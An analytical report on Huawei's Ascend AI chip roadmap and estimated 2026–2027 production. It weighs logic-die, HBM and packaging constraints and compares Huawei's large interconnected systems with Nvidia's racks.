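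If the 2027 chips fall short by the same proportion, the 960DT will do about 3.1 PFLOPS of FP4 and the 960PR about 6.2. Rubin's performance would then be about 11 times the 960DT's and 5.6 times the 960PR's. These ratios are based on the shortfall in only one generation, but they are probably better central estimates than 8.75 and 4.4, which assume that Huawei delivers everything it has announced. Nvidia's figures, by contrast, have risen. The TPP for Rubin implied by Xu's 2025 comparison was about 5% lower than the chip's current dense rating.

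A launch date also doesn't show when customers can buy a chip in quantity. Reports of Wang's speech differ on what Huawei promised for early 2027. AsiaOne reports that the company will launch the 960DT then, while 华侨网's *华为：昇腾960芯片研发超预期* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes Wang as saying that the chip should be "ready". When the 960 was still due in the fourth quarter of 2027, McGuire assumed that it would be widely available only in 2028. The same lag of a few months would put the first large shipments of the 960DT around the middle of 2027, and those of the 960PR around the end of the year. The 960PR would add little to Huawei's 2027 output, whatever its rating.

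The 910C gives some idea of how long a ramp can take. Huawei launched its 384-chip system in March 2025, and Xu said six months later that it had deployed more than 300. By September 2026 the figure was over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei therefore deployed about 50 systems a month in the first six months and just under 60 a month over the next year. By then these systems held at most about 400,000 chips, though Huawei also sells 910Cs in other forms.

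At the event where it brought the Ascend 960 forward, Huawei admitted that it can't make enough AI chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A few days later, Shilov reported that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply.

Shipping the 960DT earlier might not help with this, because each chip has 288 GB of memory, enough for three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. By the roadmap ratings, those three 950DTs would together provide 6 PFLOPS of FP4 and 12 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 4 PFLOPS and 9.6 TB/s for one 960DT. The 960DT also needs faster memory. If memory limits Huawei's production, switching to the 960DT could reduce the total computing power it makes, unless Huawei ships that chip, too, with less memory than it has announced.

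## Supply-chain estimates of how many chips can be made

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes each year, so analysts estimate the number from the supply of parts. Each chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging capacity, and whichever runs out first limits the total. For chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit is almost certainly the memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, of which only about 240,000 have HBM from Chinese factories. The rest use foreign HBM, either smuggled or from a shrinking stockpile, or slower memory that suits fewer workloads.

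### From wafers to finished chips

The method comes down to one formula:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the factory can assemble)

An Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei had 2 million good dies and 4 million good stacks, the dies would be enough for a million chips, but the memory for only 500,000. If 80% of the packages worked, Huawei would end up with 400,000 chips and a million spare dies. More dies wouldn't raise output, but another 800,000 stacks would add 80,000 chips.

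Yield affects output at every stage. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 80 whole 910C dies or about 140 of the smaller 950 dies. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 14 of the 910C dies or 50 of the 950 dies would work. At two dies per chip, that is enough for seven 910C chips or 25 950 chips. Memory wafers go through a similar process, but the factory also stacks eight or more dies, and one bad die can spoil the stack.

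Epoch AI allows five months between the start of an HBM wafer and the finished Ascend chip. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to go from starting a logic wafer to a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Both estimates could be right because they apply to different wafers. If they are, a logic wafer that SMIC starts after April, or a memory wafer that a Chinese factory starts after July, will not yield finished chips until the following year.

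### Where the logic dies come from

Epoch AI says Huawei got its TSMC dies by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, which it could use in either the 910B or the 910C. They call this stock a "die bank" and expected it to run out by about mid-2026.

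TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all of Huawei's estimated Ascend shipments for 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2 and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed no more than about 2.8 million. Patel and colleagues say SMIC also made Ascend dies in that period, but how many can't be worked out from the number of finished chips.

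For later years, Huawei's chip output depends on SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate of that capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They say Ascend would need at most 20,000 of these monthly wafers to yield "millions" of dies a month. They must mean millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works.

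A rough calculation is consistent with their broader claim that SMIC has capacity to spare. If SMIC made all the dies for the 1.5 million chips of 2026, with the poor yields in Epoch AI's phone-chip example and a fifth of packages failing, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of 60,000.

But the estimate of SMIC's capacity is in doubt. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000. At that level, Ascend chips would take up more than half of SMIC's most advanced capacity, and Huawei also needs the same factories for its phone chips. Patel and colleagues write that phone chips had been getting most of the capacity because small dies yield better and make more business sense.

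Huawei is also building its own factories. Two plants dedicated to its chips should start up late in 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. Tom's Hardware says they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, although it isn't clear who owns them. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. With an eight-month lag, plants that open late in 2026 will add very little before the second half of 2027.

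### Is memory really the limit?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory, rather than logic, would hold Huawei back. If Huawei could have matched every available die with HBM, they estimated, it would have made 1,175,000 chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026 the difference was far larger: over 5 million 910Cs with unlimited memory, and about 300,000 with Chinese-made memory alone. (Chris McGuire's figure of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, which he attributes to SemiAnalysis, is much closer to this forecast for 2026 than to the firm's own number for 2025.)

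They also point out that in trade talks, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography tools. This is consistent with a shortage of memory, but it is weak evidence about factory output, since officials may ask for what they think they can get.

This account fits the 950PR less well. If Epoch AI is right that the chip uses memory close to LPDDR, which China makes in quantity, the HBM shortage shouldn't limit it. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs for 2026 would fall short of demand. Chinese media reported in October that Eric Xu had told a press session that the volume of 950PRs on the market was still "not large" (Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026)). If SMIC had been able to supply dies for 5 million chips, Huawei could presumably have made many more 950PRs.

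Something other than HBM is therefore holding back the 950PR, possibly SMIC's yields on the newer N+3 process, packaging, or the eight months that each wafer takes. Alternatively, Xu may be right that the memory is a low-cost HBM, in which case the 950PR competes with the 950DT for the same scarce production lines. The forecast of plentiful dies was mainly about the older 910C and looks too optimistic for the 950.

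Packaging gets less attention than the other two limits, partly because China is fairly strong at it. Epoch AI notes that Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers. Epoch AI's projections assume HBM remains the tightest limit through 2028. If logic or packaging runs short first, its figures for domestic output become upper bounds.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

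Huawei could keep making 910Cs after the US restricted HBM sales because Chinese companies had stocked up first. The US announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold China 7 million HBM stacks between the announcement and the deadline, and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

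Patel and colleagues say this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is 13 million divided by eight. That leaves nothing for failed packages or for other Chinese chip companies. Epoch AI allows for both. It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work, then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

Used in 910Bs: 300,000 chips × 4 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million

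Used in 910Cs: 610,000 chips × 8 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million

Left at the start of 2026: 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million stacks

Chips this supports: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 910Cs

The estimate is sensitive to both the percentage of packages that work and Huawei's share of the stockpile because it is the difference between two large numbers. The remaining stacks are enough for 410,000 chips if 90% of packages work, but only 150,000 if 70% do. Changing Huawei's share of the stockpile to 90% or 70% happens to give the same two results.

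Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips to account for memory smuggled in during 2025, which brings its 910C total to 430,000. It assumes that Huawei put this memory into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. Huawei can't use the old stacks in its newer chip, the 950DT, because most are 16 GB HBM2E, and its smaller version needs four faster 24 GB stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei probably won't make the 910C in large numbers.

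### Chinese-made memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis and assumes that Huawei gets a falling share of CXMT's HBM, because other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, need memory as well. A smaller company, XMC, also makes HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that it produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

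| | End of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers a month at 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | – |
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | – | 75% | 70% | 65% |

SemiAnalysis seems to have become more optimistic about CXMT over the past year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 wafers a month by 2030, counting ordinary memory as well as HBM. In the newer figures, CXMT processes 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, and these are 20% of its total, which implies that it reaches 500,000 wafers a month two years earlier than previously forecast.

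Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as monthly rates that CXMT reaches at the end of each year. With a five-month lag, chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT increased its starts in a straight line, those wafers would total about 105,000, far fewer than the 360,000 obtained by multiplying the 2026 rate of 30,000 by 12. Epoch AI says that its two timing adjustments together cut Huawei's 2026 output of chips with domestic HBM by a factor of four, so it must assume a slightly slower start than the straight line does.

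Huawei's share of those wafers, including XMC's, would be about 90,000. Epoch AI expects them to supply enough memory for 240,000 950DTs, which need 1.2 million stacks if a fifth of packages fail. Each wafer would then yield around 13 stacks, or a little over 100 good memory dies out of several hundred. This rough calculation suggests that Epoch AI expects CXMT's early yields to be poor. Better yields could raise Huawei's output a good deal without new factories.

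The 240,000 figure is broadly in line with the older SemiAnalysis forecast, in which CXMT makes about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's three-quarters share would be 1.5 million. This agreement is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI's model uses later data from SemiAnalysis.

How fast CXMT can expand also depends on equipment. In September 2025, it hadn't yet built the lines to convert most of its ordinary memory production to HBM. Patel and colleagues thought it would build them despite export controls, since it had stockpiled years' worth of tools. Japanese suppliers could still sell it the machines that etch vertical connections through memory dies, and it could stack the dies with older, slower machines at little extra cost. They considered CXMT's ramp "inevitable" but thought well-designed controls could slow it massively.

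### Smuggled memory

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much HBM is smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the published revenue of two companies allegedly involved in the trade. It treats sudden increases above their normal revenue as sales of smuggled memory, converts the money to gigabytes at an assumed $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the total to Huawei. For 2026, this comes to enough memory for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

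There are two reasons to doubt it in particular. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the same two companies' revenue had returned to normal, and they believed the scheme had stopped, though other smuggling might have continued. Epoch AI's price is also questionable. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one 24 GB stack, that is about $167 per GB, or 11 times Epoch AI's figure.

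The memory in 80,000 950DTs would cost about $115 million at $15 per GB, but nearly $1.3 billion at $4,000 a stack. If the suspect companies are charging close to the new $4,000 price, their extra revenue came from much less memory than Epoch AI calculated. They may be charging much less, because the Shenzhen price comes at the end of the chain, after each middleman has added a margin. The old price of several hundred dollars a stack is close to $15 per GB, so the estimate for 2025 is more reliable than the one for 2026.

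The route Stan describes helps explain the high price. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens and lift off the memory, but many stacks crack or warp in the process.

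That method would be hard to scale to millions of stacks. The account comes mostly from anonymous dealers and includes no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

### Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026

Adding up the four sources gives Epoch AI's median for the year:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Basis of the estimate |
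|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably close to LPDDR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported target |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | Stockpile sum and smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Memory wafer starts and yields |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Revenue of suspected smugglers |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | |

SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei would make only about 300,000 chips in 2026 without foreign HBM, and the table shows how Huawei could make five times as many. Half of them are prefill chips that use LPDDR instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered LPDDR but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models and for serving them at scale. Most of the remaining difference comes from foreign HBM that SemiAnalysis expected to be gone.

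Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a reported Huawei target, so the two figures may partly reflect the same plans.

An earlier report implies fewer chips than Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Bloomberg reported in autumn 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies are enough for only 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure would require 3 million dies, even without packaging losses.

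Huawei's comments this autumn also suggest that customers will have fewer than 1.5 million chips by December. Xu said that 950DT systems were still in testing and that volume supply should begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei may well make many of the 320,000 950DTs in the table this year, but most will probably reach customers in 2027. The 950PR may also fall short of its 750,000. Mass production began in March and Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, which leaves little time to scale up from a volume that was "not large".

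If nearly all the 950DTs are delayed and the 950PR reaches two-thirds of its target, Huawei will deliver about 930,000 chips in 2026. If only the 950DTs are delayed, it will deliver about 1.2 million. Either total would be more than it delivered in 2025.

The 910C figures are easier to believe. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed 384-chip systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne, and these systems hold roughly 400,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and would make another 430,000 in 2026, so a bit under half would be in these systems and the rest in ordinary servers. That split is plausible, but the number of deployed chips only sets a minimum for production and doesn't confirm the total.

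### Checking the count against revenue

Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, the Financial Times reported in the spring. Dividing by 1.5 million chips gives an average of $8,000. That is suspiciously low, because even the cheapest of the three chips cost more. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives prices for complete accelerator cards, which include the chip, its memory and other components:

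| Chip | Units (Epoch AI) | Price per card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | about $8,900 at the start of 2026 | $6.7 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | about $13,400 at the start of 2026 | $5.8 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | about $37,300 in September 2026 | $11.9 billion |

The total is about $24 billion, twice what Huawei expected. Without the 950DT, it is $12.5 billion, very close to the forecast. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had received by spring, most of which were for the 950PR. The forecast revenue is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's numbers for the two older chips if most 950DT sales fall in 2027, which agrees with what Xu said about timing.

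The close match is probably partly luck. In 2025, $7.5 billion from 800,000 chips works out to about $9,400 each, although most were 910Cs, which sold for about $13,400 a card soon afterwards. Huawei probably receives less than the full card price, after reseller margins and discounts for large customers, or else it made fewer chips than analysts think. If Huawei receives only 80% of the card price, $12 billion would represent about 1.4 million 950PRs and 910Cs in the same proportions, instead of 1.1 million.

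Prices have also risen since the forecast. By September the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, up from about 60,000, and the 910C more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000. The same $12 billion would now buy fewer chips, so revenue above the forecast wouldn't necessarily mean higher production. Reuters' price for the 950DT, over 250,000 yuan, is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. At that price the 950DT provides just over half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, instead of matching it, although this compares a card with a chip.

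Supply, rather than demand, limits these numbers. The people who gave the Financial Times the revenue forecast said it could rise if production grew faster than planned. Because buyers are waiting for every chip, sales figures are a reasonable guide to production, with a delay, but they would be much less reliable if Huawei had unsold stock.

### How many chips Nvidia makes

Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million Nvidia chips for 2026, using much the same method as for Huawei. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers the world's memory makers devote to HBM, assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the output in 2026, and divides that share by the memory in each chip.

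The estimates of chip numbers and memory are consistent with each other, although this doesn't show that either is correct. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips has 288 GB of HBM, as the B300 does, they contain about 1.7 billion GB in total. Huawei's 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made memory contain 23 million GB at 96 GB each. Nvidia's total is about 74 times Huawei's, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 73 times as much usable HBM.

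Errors are likely to be smaller for Nvidia than for Huawei. McGuire's estimate of 6.75 million Nvidia chips for 2026 is 14% higher than Epoch AI's. For Huawei, one estimate of 1.5 million chips is nearly double another of 800,000 (from Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies). Analysts closely follow production at the three large suppliers that sell Nvidia its memory, and Nvidia doesn't depend on smugglers or a hidden stockpile.

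Nvidia's statements are more useful for estimating where its chips go than how many are made. According to Tom's Hardware, chief executive Jensen Huang said in spring 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. The company also told investors that it was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Nearly all of the 5.9 million chips should therefore go to customers outside China, unless H200 sales there resume.

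### What could change in 2027

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027, presumably because companies such as Google and AMD will need more for their own accelerators. World supply would have to grow by 18% for Nvidia to get as much memory as in 2026. If supply grew by half, Nvidia would get 27% more, enough for about 7.5 million chips with the same memory as today's. Nvidia could make more if it put less memory in each chip, which it is reportedly considering for Rubin Ultra.

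Huawei's domestic memory supply should grow much faster, from a very low base. With the same straight-line ramp and five-month lag, CXMT would start about 385,000 HBM wafers in time for chips finished in 2027, 3.6 times as many as for 2026. Because Huawei would get a smaller share of these wafers, its own supply would be about 3.4 times the 2026 level. At unchanged yields, that would be enough for about 800,000 950DT chips with 96 GB each, or about 270,000 of the new 960DT chips with 288 GB each.

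Huawei will no longer be able to draw on the stockpile, so it has to replace 430,000 910Cs before its total can grow. If it again makes 750,000 chips with slower memory, domestic HBM would bring the total to between 1 million and 1.6 million, depending on how Huawei divides the HBM between the 950DT and 960DT. The total could be higher if CXMT's yields improve, as Epoch AI expects, or if SMIC's new capacity lets Huawei make more PR chips. But the number of chips may not rise much, even with three times as much Chinese-made HBM.

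The 960DT may not use much of that memory. The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. Each 960DT would need eight stacks of 36 GB or twelve of 24 GB, which would cost $32,000 to $48,000 at $4,000 a stack. For 100,000 chips, smugglers would have to deliver 800,000 to 1.2 million usable stacks. The 80,000 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling in 2026 contain only 320,000 stacks.

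If the report is right, the 960DT will probably be scarce in 2027, and the 950DT and the PR chips will make up most of Huawei's output. Xu thinks the world's supply of AI chips will catch up with demand in about 2029, and that China may take a little longer.

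## How linking thousands of chips offsets weaker ones

Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips spend part of that time exchanging data or waiting for it. Ratings for single chips don't account for this. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into one fast network than Nvidia does, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best. Better links can bring each chip closer to its rated speed, but they don't increase the number of chips Huawei has.

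### Fast networks and the slower ones between them

The fastest network in a data centre reaches only a limited group of chips, the scale-up domain. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, the domain is 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Each can send 900 GB/s to the others while receiving as much. Data for a chip in another rack travels over a separate scale-out network at 100 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed. Huawei's first large system, the CloudMatrix 384, has 384 Ascend 910Cs in its domain, with about 400 GB/s each. (Huawei sells the machine as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service built on it, but analysts use that name for both.)

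The slow network matters when the work doesn't fit inside the domain. A rack of 72 B300s has about 20.7 TB of memory. A model with ten trillion parameters takes up 5 TB in FP4, so one rack can serve it with plenty of room left for users' conversations. Training the same model takes far more memory, because the chips also store gradients and the optimiser's running totals. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 TB for this model, which would need eight of Nvidia's racks. Some traffic then has to use the slow network, whereas a large enough SuperPoD could keep it all on the fast one.

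陈 (2026), in *一文看懂昇腾超节点*, reports Huawei simulations of a cluster of 100,000 chips, in which communication can take up more than 40% of training time and utilisation is often below 30%. In these simulations, building the cluster from SuperPoDs of 4,000 chips gives 2.75 times the utilisation of building it from eight-chip servers.

Those figures are consistent only if the eight-chip cluster spends much more than 40% of its time on communication. If communication took 40% of a run, eliminating it would make the run 1.67 times as fast. A speedup of 2.75 times requires communication to take at least 64% of the baseline run. The simulation also doesn't show how a SuperPoD compares with Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which is much harder to beat than an eight-chip server.

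### Why models split into experts suit large domains

Many leading models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, which is called wide expert parallelism.

Suppose a layer has 256 experts, each token uses eight of them, and each chip handles 64 tokens at a time. With 32 chips, each chip holds eight experts, and each expert receives an average of 64 tokens per step. With 256 chips, each chip holds one expert, which receives an average of 512 tokens. Each chip then reads an eighth as many expert weights and uses each one for eight times as many tokens. Memory bandwidth limits Huawei's Ascend 950DT until about 125 tokens share each fetch of a weight, and only the larger group passes that threshold. Holding fewer experts also leaves each chip more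 memory for conversations.

Nvidia has less need for a large domain. In the same example, a 72-chip rack would give each expert 144 tokens. Doubling the batch to 128 tokens per chip would raise that to 288, just above the B300's threshold of about 280. Huawei's gains also taper off once each chip holds a single expert. Beyond 256 chips, the operator in this example would have to copy or split experts, so expert parallelism alone is a weak argument for domains of 8,000 chips.

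Spreading experts across chips adds communication, because in every layer each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to come back. According to Epoch AI, these messages are so small that the time they take depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive them than on the bandwidth of its links. That suits Huawei, whose links have less bandwidth.

智东西's *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解* (2026), a glowing account of Huawei's newest systems, reports a test in which Huawei's system software cut the time for a 1 KB message in this kind of traffic from 70 microseconds to 8.6. A model with 60 expert layers needs 120 such exchanges for every token it generates. Together they would take 8.4 milliseconds at 70 microseconds each, but only about 1 millisecond at 8.6 microseconds each. Huawei is aiming for less than 10 milliseconds per token in total, so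 the slower exchanges would use up most of that time.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 rack

The best-known comparison of whole systems is *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's first Blackwell rack. Most of the figures below come from the study's table, as reproduced in the April 2025 Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The last row is a rough estimate from chip prices.

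| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Dense 16-bit PFLOPS | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity, TB | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, TB/s one way | 65 | 134 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Accelerators alone, $ million | 2.9 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

A 910C has about 31% of the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's chip, but Huawei's system uses 5.3 times as many chips, which gives it 1.7 times the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's rack. Huawei's system leads on every performance measure in the table, even though each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's on all of them. However, the comparison is at 16 bits, and Nvidia's rack would perform better on models that run in FP8 or FP4, which the 910C does not support.

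Huawei's system draws less power per chip than Nvidia's, 1.46 kW compared with 2.01 kW, but each chip does so much less arithmetic that the system needs 2.3 times as much power for the same work. Patel and colleagues have since estimated slightly higher ratios of 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for power per operation. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

In the price row, 384 Huawei cards cost $5.1 million at about $13,400 each, Reuters' figure for the start of 2026. The 72 Nvidia chips cost $2.9 million at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, which is a newer chip than the one in the GB200 rack. At these prices, the two companies' accelerators cost about the same per 16-bit operation. Huawei's total is 1.8 times Nvidia's for the accelerators alone, and the ratio is probably higher for complete systems because Huawei has to connect 16 racks and Nvidia only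 one.

### Huawei's comparison with the NVL144

Xu centred the keynote on Huawei's 2025 roadmap around the company's next system, the Atlas 950. It would link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips and supply 8 EFLOPS at FP8 or 16 EFLOPS at FP4. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power.

The first number compares Huawei's packages with the dies in Nvidia's rack, now renamed the NVL72. Counting packages on both sides gives a ratio of about 114. Counting dies on both sides gives the same ratio, because each Ascend 950, like each Nvidia package, has two logic dies.

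Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many packages to get 6.7 times the computing power. Each Huawei package would deliver 0.98 PFLOPS of FP8, about a seventeenth of the 16.6 PFLOPS that Xu's comparison implies for a Rubin package. Dividing 56.8 by 6.7 would understate this gap as 8.5 times.

Xu also said the Atlas 950 would have 62 times the total link bandwidth of the Nvidia rack, but it would have 114 times as many packages, so each would have only a little over half as much bandwidth as one of Nvidia's. He put Huawei's memory lead at 15-fold, which probably understates its lead in HBM alone. With 1,152 TB in the Atlas 950, that ratio implies that Nvidia's rack has about 77 TB, or more than 1 TB per package. No Rubin package has that much HBM, so the figure presumably includes memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors.

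Xu also said that the Atlas 950 would stay ahead "on all fronts" of the NVL576, a larger Nvidia system then planned for 2027. In 2025, Nvidia still counted dies rather than chips in its system names, so this was probably a smaller machine than the 576-chip system that Epoch AI now lists under that name for 2028. At Epoch AI's median of 38 PFLOPS of FP4 for each Rubin Ultra, the 576-chip version would reach about 22 EFLOPS, more than a full Atlas 950.

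### Full bandwidth or a hierarchy

Nvidia's rack has what engineers call a non-blocking network. All 72 chips can transmit at full speed simultaneously, whichever chips they are sending to, so programmers don't have to worry about where in the rack a piece of work runs. The CloudMatrix 384 works the same way, according to Epoch AI, with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. (Patel and colleagues describe it as entirely optical.)

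Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips. Its design, UB-Mesh, has three levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups joined by another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections. Traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested.

Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth for the 950, which Epoch AI takes to be 1 TB/s in each direction. That is slightly more than Blackwell's 0.9 TB/s and a bit over half of Rubin's 1.8 TB/s. But the companies' ratings mean different things, because Nvidia's is the speed at which a chip can reach any part of the rack, while Huawei's is only the speed at which a chip can put data into the network.

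Huawei does not publish two other figures that would show how good its network is. Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. In a Blackwell rack, it is about 32 TB/s each way (36 chips × 0.9 TB/s per chip). Pairwise bandwidth is the rate between two particular chips, which in a hierarchical network depends on how far apart they are.

The number of optical modules gives a rough estimate of bandwidth at the middle level, between cabinets. 智东西 reports just over 4,000 modules in an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, or about four per chip. If they are 800-gigabit modules, the size Huawei uses for comparison elsewhere, each can send 100 GB/s, which gives each chip at most 0.4 TB/s for traffic leaving its cabinet. If half of the modules are at the switch end of the links, each chip has only 0.2 TB/s.

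On that estimate, Huawei's bandwidth drops by 60% to 80% outside a cabinet of 64 chips, while Nvidia's drops by almost 90% outside a rack of 72. Beyond those limits, Huawei's network would still be two to four times as fast as Nvidia's. The same calculation isn't possible for the top level of Huawei's network, which links groups of 1,024 chips. If each chip had only 0.1 TB/s there, an 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would perform much like eight 1,024-chip systems connected by an ordinary scale-out network.

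Nvidia could build something similar but has less reason to, because its stronger chips can keep most of the heavy communication inside one rack. It is still increasing the number of chips per domain, and Epoch AI lists 576 for Rubin Ultra and possibly 1,152 for Feynman, the generation after that.

Huawei isn't the only company to accept a hierarchy, or the first to build at this scale. 第一财经's *昇腾950超节点真机亮相2026世界人工智能大会* (2026) reports that Huawei's website called the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 the largest SuperPoD in the industry. Google links 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in a single pod, using a three-dimensional grid in which speed also depends on location. Huawei's claim is therefore true only if its definition of a SuperPoD excludes such grids.

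### Optics and failures

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but they don't reach far. Xu said they could connect two cabinets at most. 陶 (2026) writes in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that Nvidia's copper links deteriorate beyond about a metre, which helps explain why its domain hasn't grown beyond a single rack. Larger domains need optical links, with a module at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back.

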